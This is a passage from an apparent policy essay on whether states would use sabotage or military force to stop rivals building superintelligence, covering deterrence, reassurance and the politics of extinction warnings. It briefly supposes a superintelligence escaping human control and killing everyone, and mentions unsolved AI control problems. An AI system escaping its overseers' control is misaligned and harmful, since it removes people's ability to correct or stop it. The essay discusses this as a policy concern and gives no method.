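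Hendrycks and colleagues expect the opposite, a stalemate in which the threat of sabotage postpones superintelligence and leads rivals to accept inspections. This is most plausible if nobody has to carry out the threat. Deterrence also requires the victim to know it was attacked, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some forms of sabotage partly because training runs are so unpredictable that an attack can pass for an ordinary failure. A company that mistakes sabotage for its own engineers' error will try to fix the error and start the run again.

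### Would anyone really attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would use force against a rival's AI. Leaders may not believe in superintelligence, cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Israel's record partly supports the last point. Its ministers were most willing to act when they expected little retaliation, as in Syria in 2007, and they drew back in 2011 after hearing about the likely casualties.

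But the same three scholars also recall the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a state might take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself and feared a decisive and permanent disadvantage. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war. Fear of falling behind in AI would then lead to war by making an existing dispute harder to settle, without any leader having to decide to bomb a data centre because of superintelligence.

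Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 were acts of war, not attempts to stop anyone from developing AI. They are relevant to whether data centres are vulnerable, but not to whether a government would start a war to destroy one.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make a preventive attack less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Their argument depends on how uncertain a rival is likely to be. To fear being trampled, the rival must believe that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it to destroy others. If the rival puts the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it, the overall probability is 10%. In the first row of the table, where an attack has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war and being trampled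 is as bad as such a war, the threshold is 5%, so an attack looks worthwhile. If the United States could lower the rival's third estimate to 15%, the overall probability would fall below 4% and an attack would no longer look worthwhile.

Such a promise is hard to make believable. A government with overwhelming power might lose little by breaking its word, and one leader's promise may not bind the next, as Iran found when Donald Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to trample anyone, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. But they admit that some stronger measures depend on technology that does not exist yet.

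This kind of reassurance addresses only the fear of what a rival would do with superintelligence. A Chinese leader who believed that an American superintelligence would escape control and kill everyone would not be reassured by a promise that Americans would use it kindly. He would want evidence that they could control it, or an agreement that they would not build it.

### Dangerous to say and possibly true

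People who believe that AI may kill everyone can reply to any comparison with Israel's wars that a warning can encourage reckless decisions and still be correct. Leaders have used existential claims to argue for air raids, but that does not show that superintelligence is safe, just as Menachem Begin's misuse of the Holocaust against Yasser Arafat did not show that Saddam Hussein was harmless. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could be the worst choice.

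That reply is right, so the claim should not be judged by its political effects. But even if superintelligence could cause extinction, bombing a data centre might not prevent it, so the case for force needs a separate argument. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break a treaty on AI unless they fear the consequences. Scher and colleagues add that governments would probably use force anyway if they were frightened enough, so it is better to agree in advance on when they may use it and when they must stop.

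Both arguments could be right, though the history of nuclear weapons gives them mixed support. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, which suggests that mild penalties may not be enough. Yet Israel has fought two wars against Iran's programme and is still debating whether to start a third. A state that cannot end a programme by force may have to keep attacking it, and each attack on a nuclear-armed state would risk nuclear war.

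People who warn about AI can also make their claim easier to test by saying what would prove them wrong or end the emergency. Netanyahu came to tie the Iranian threat to the regime's survival, which no inspector could measure. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions they propose once researchers have a record of several years of solving AI control problems and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. A government could at least ask experts whether this has happened, though they may never agree.
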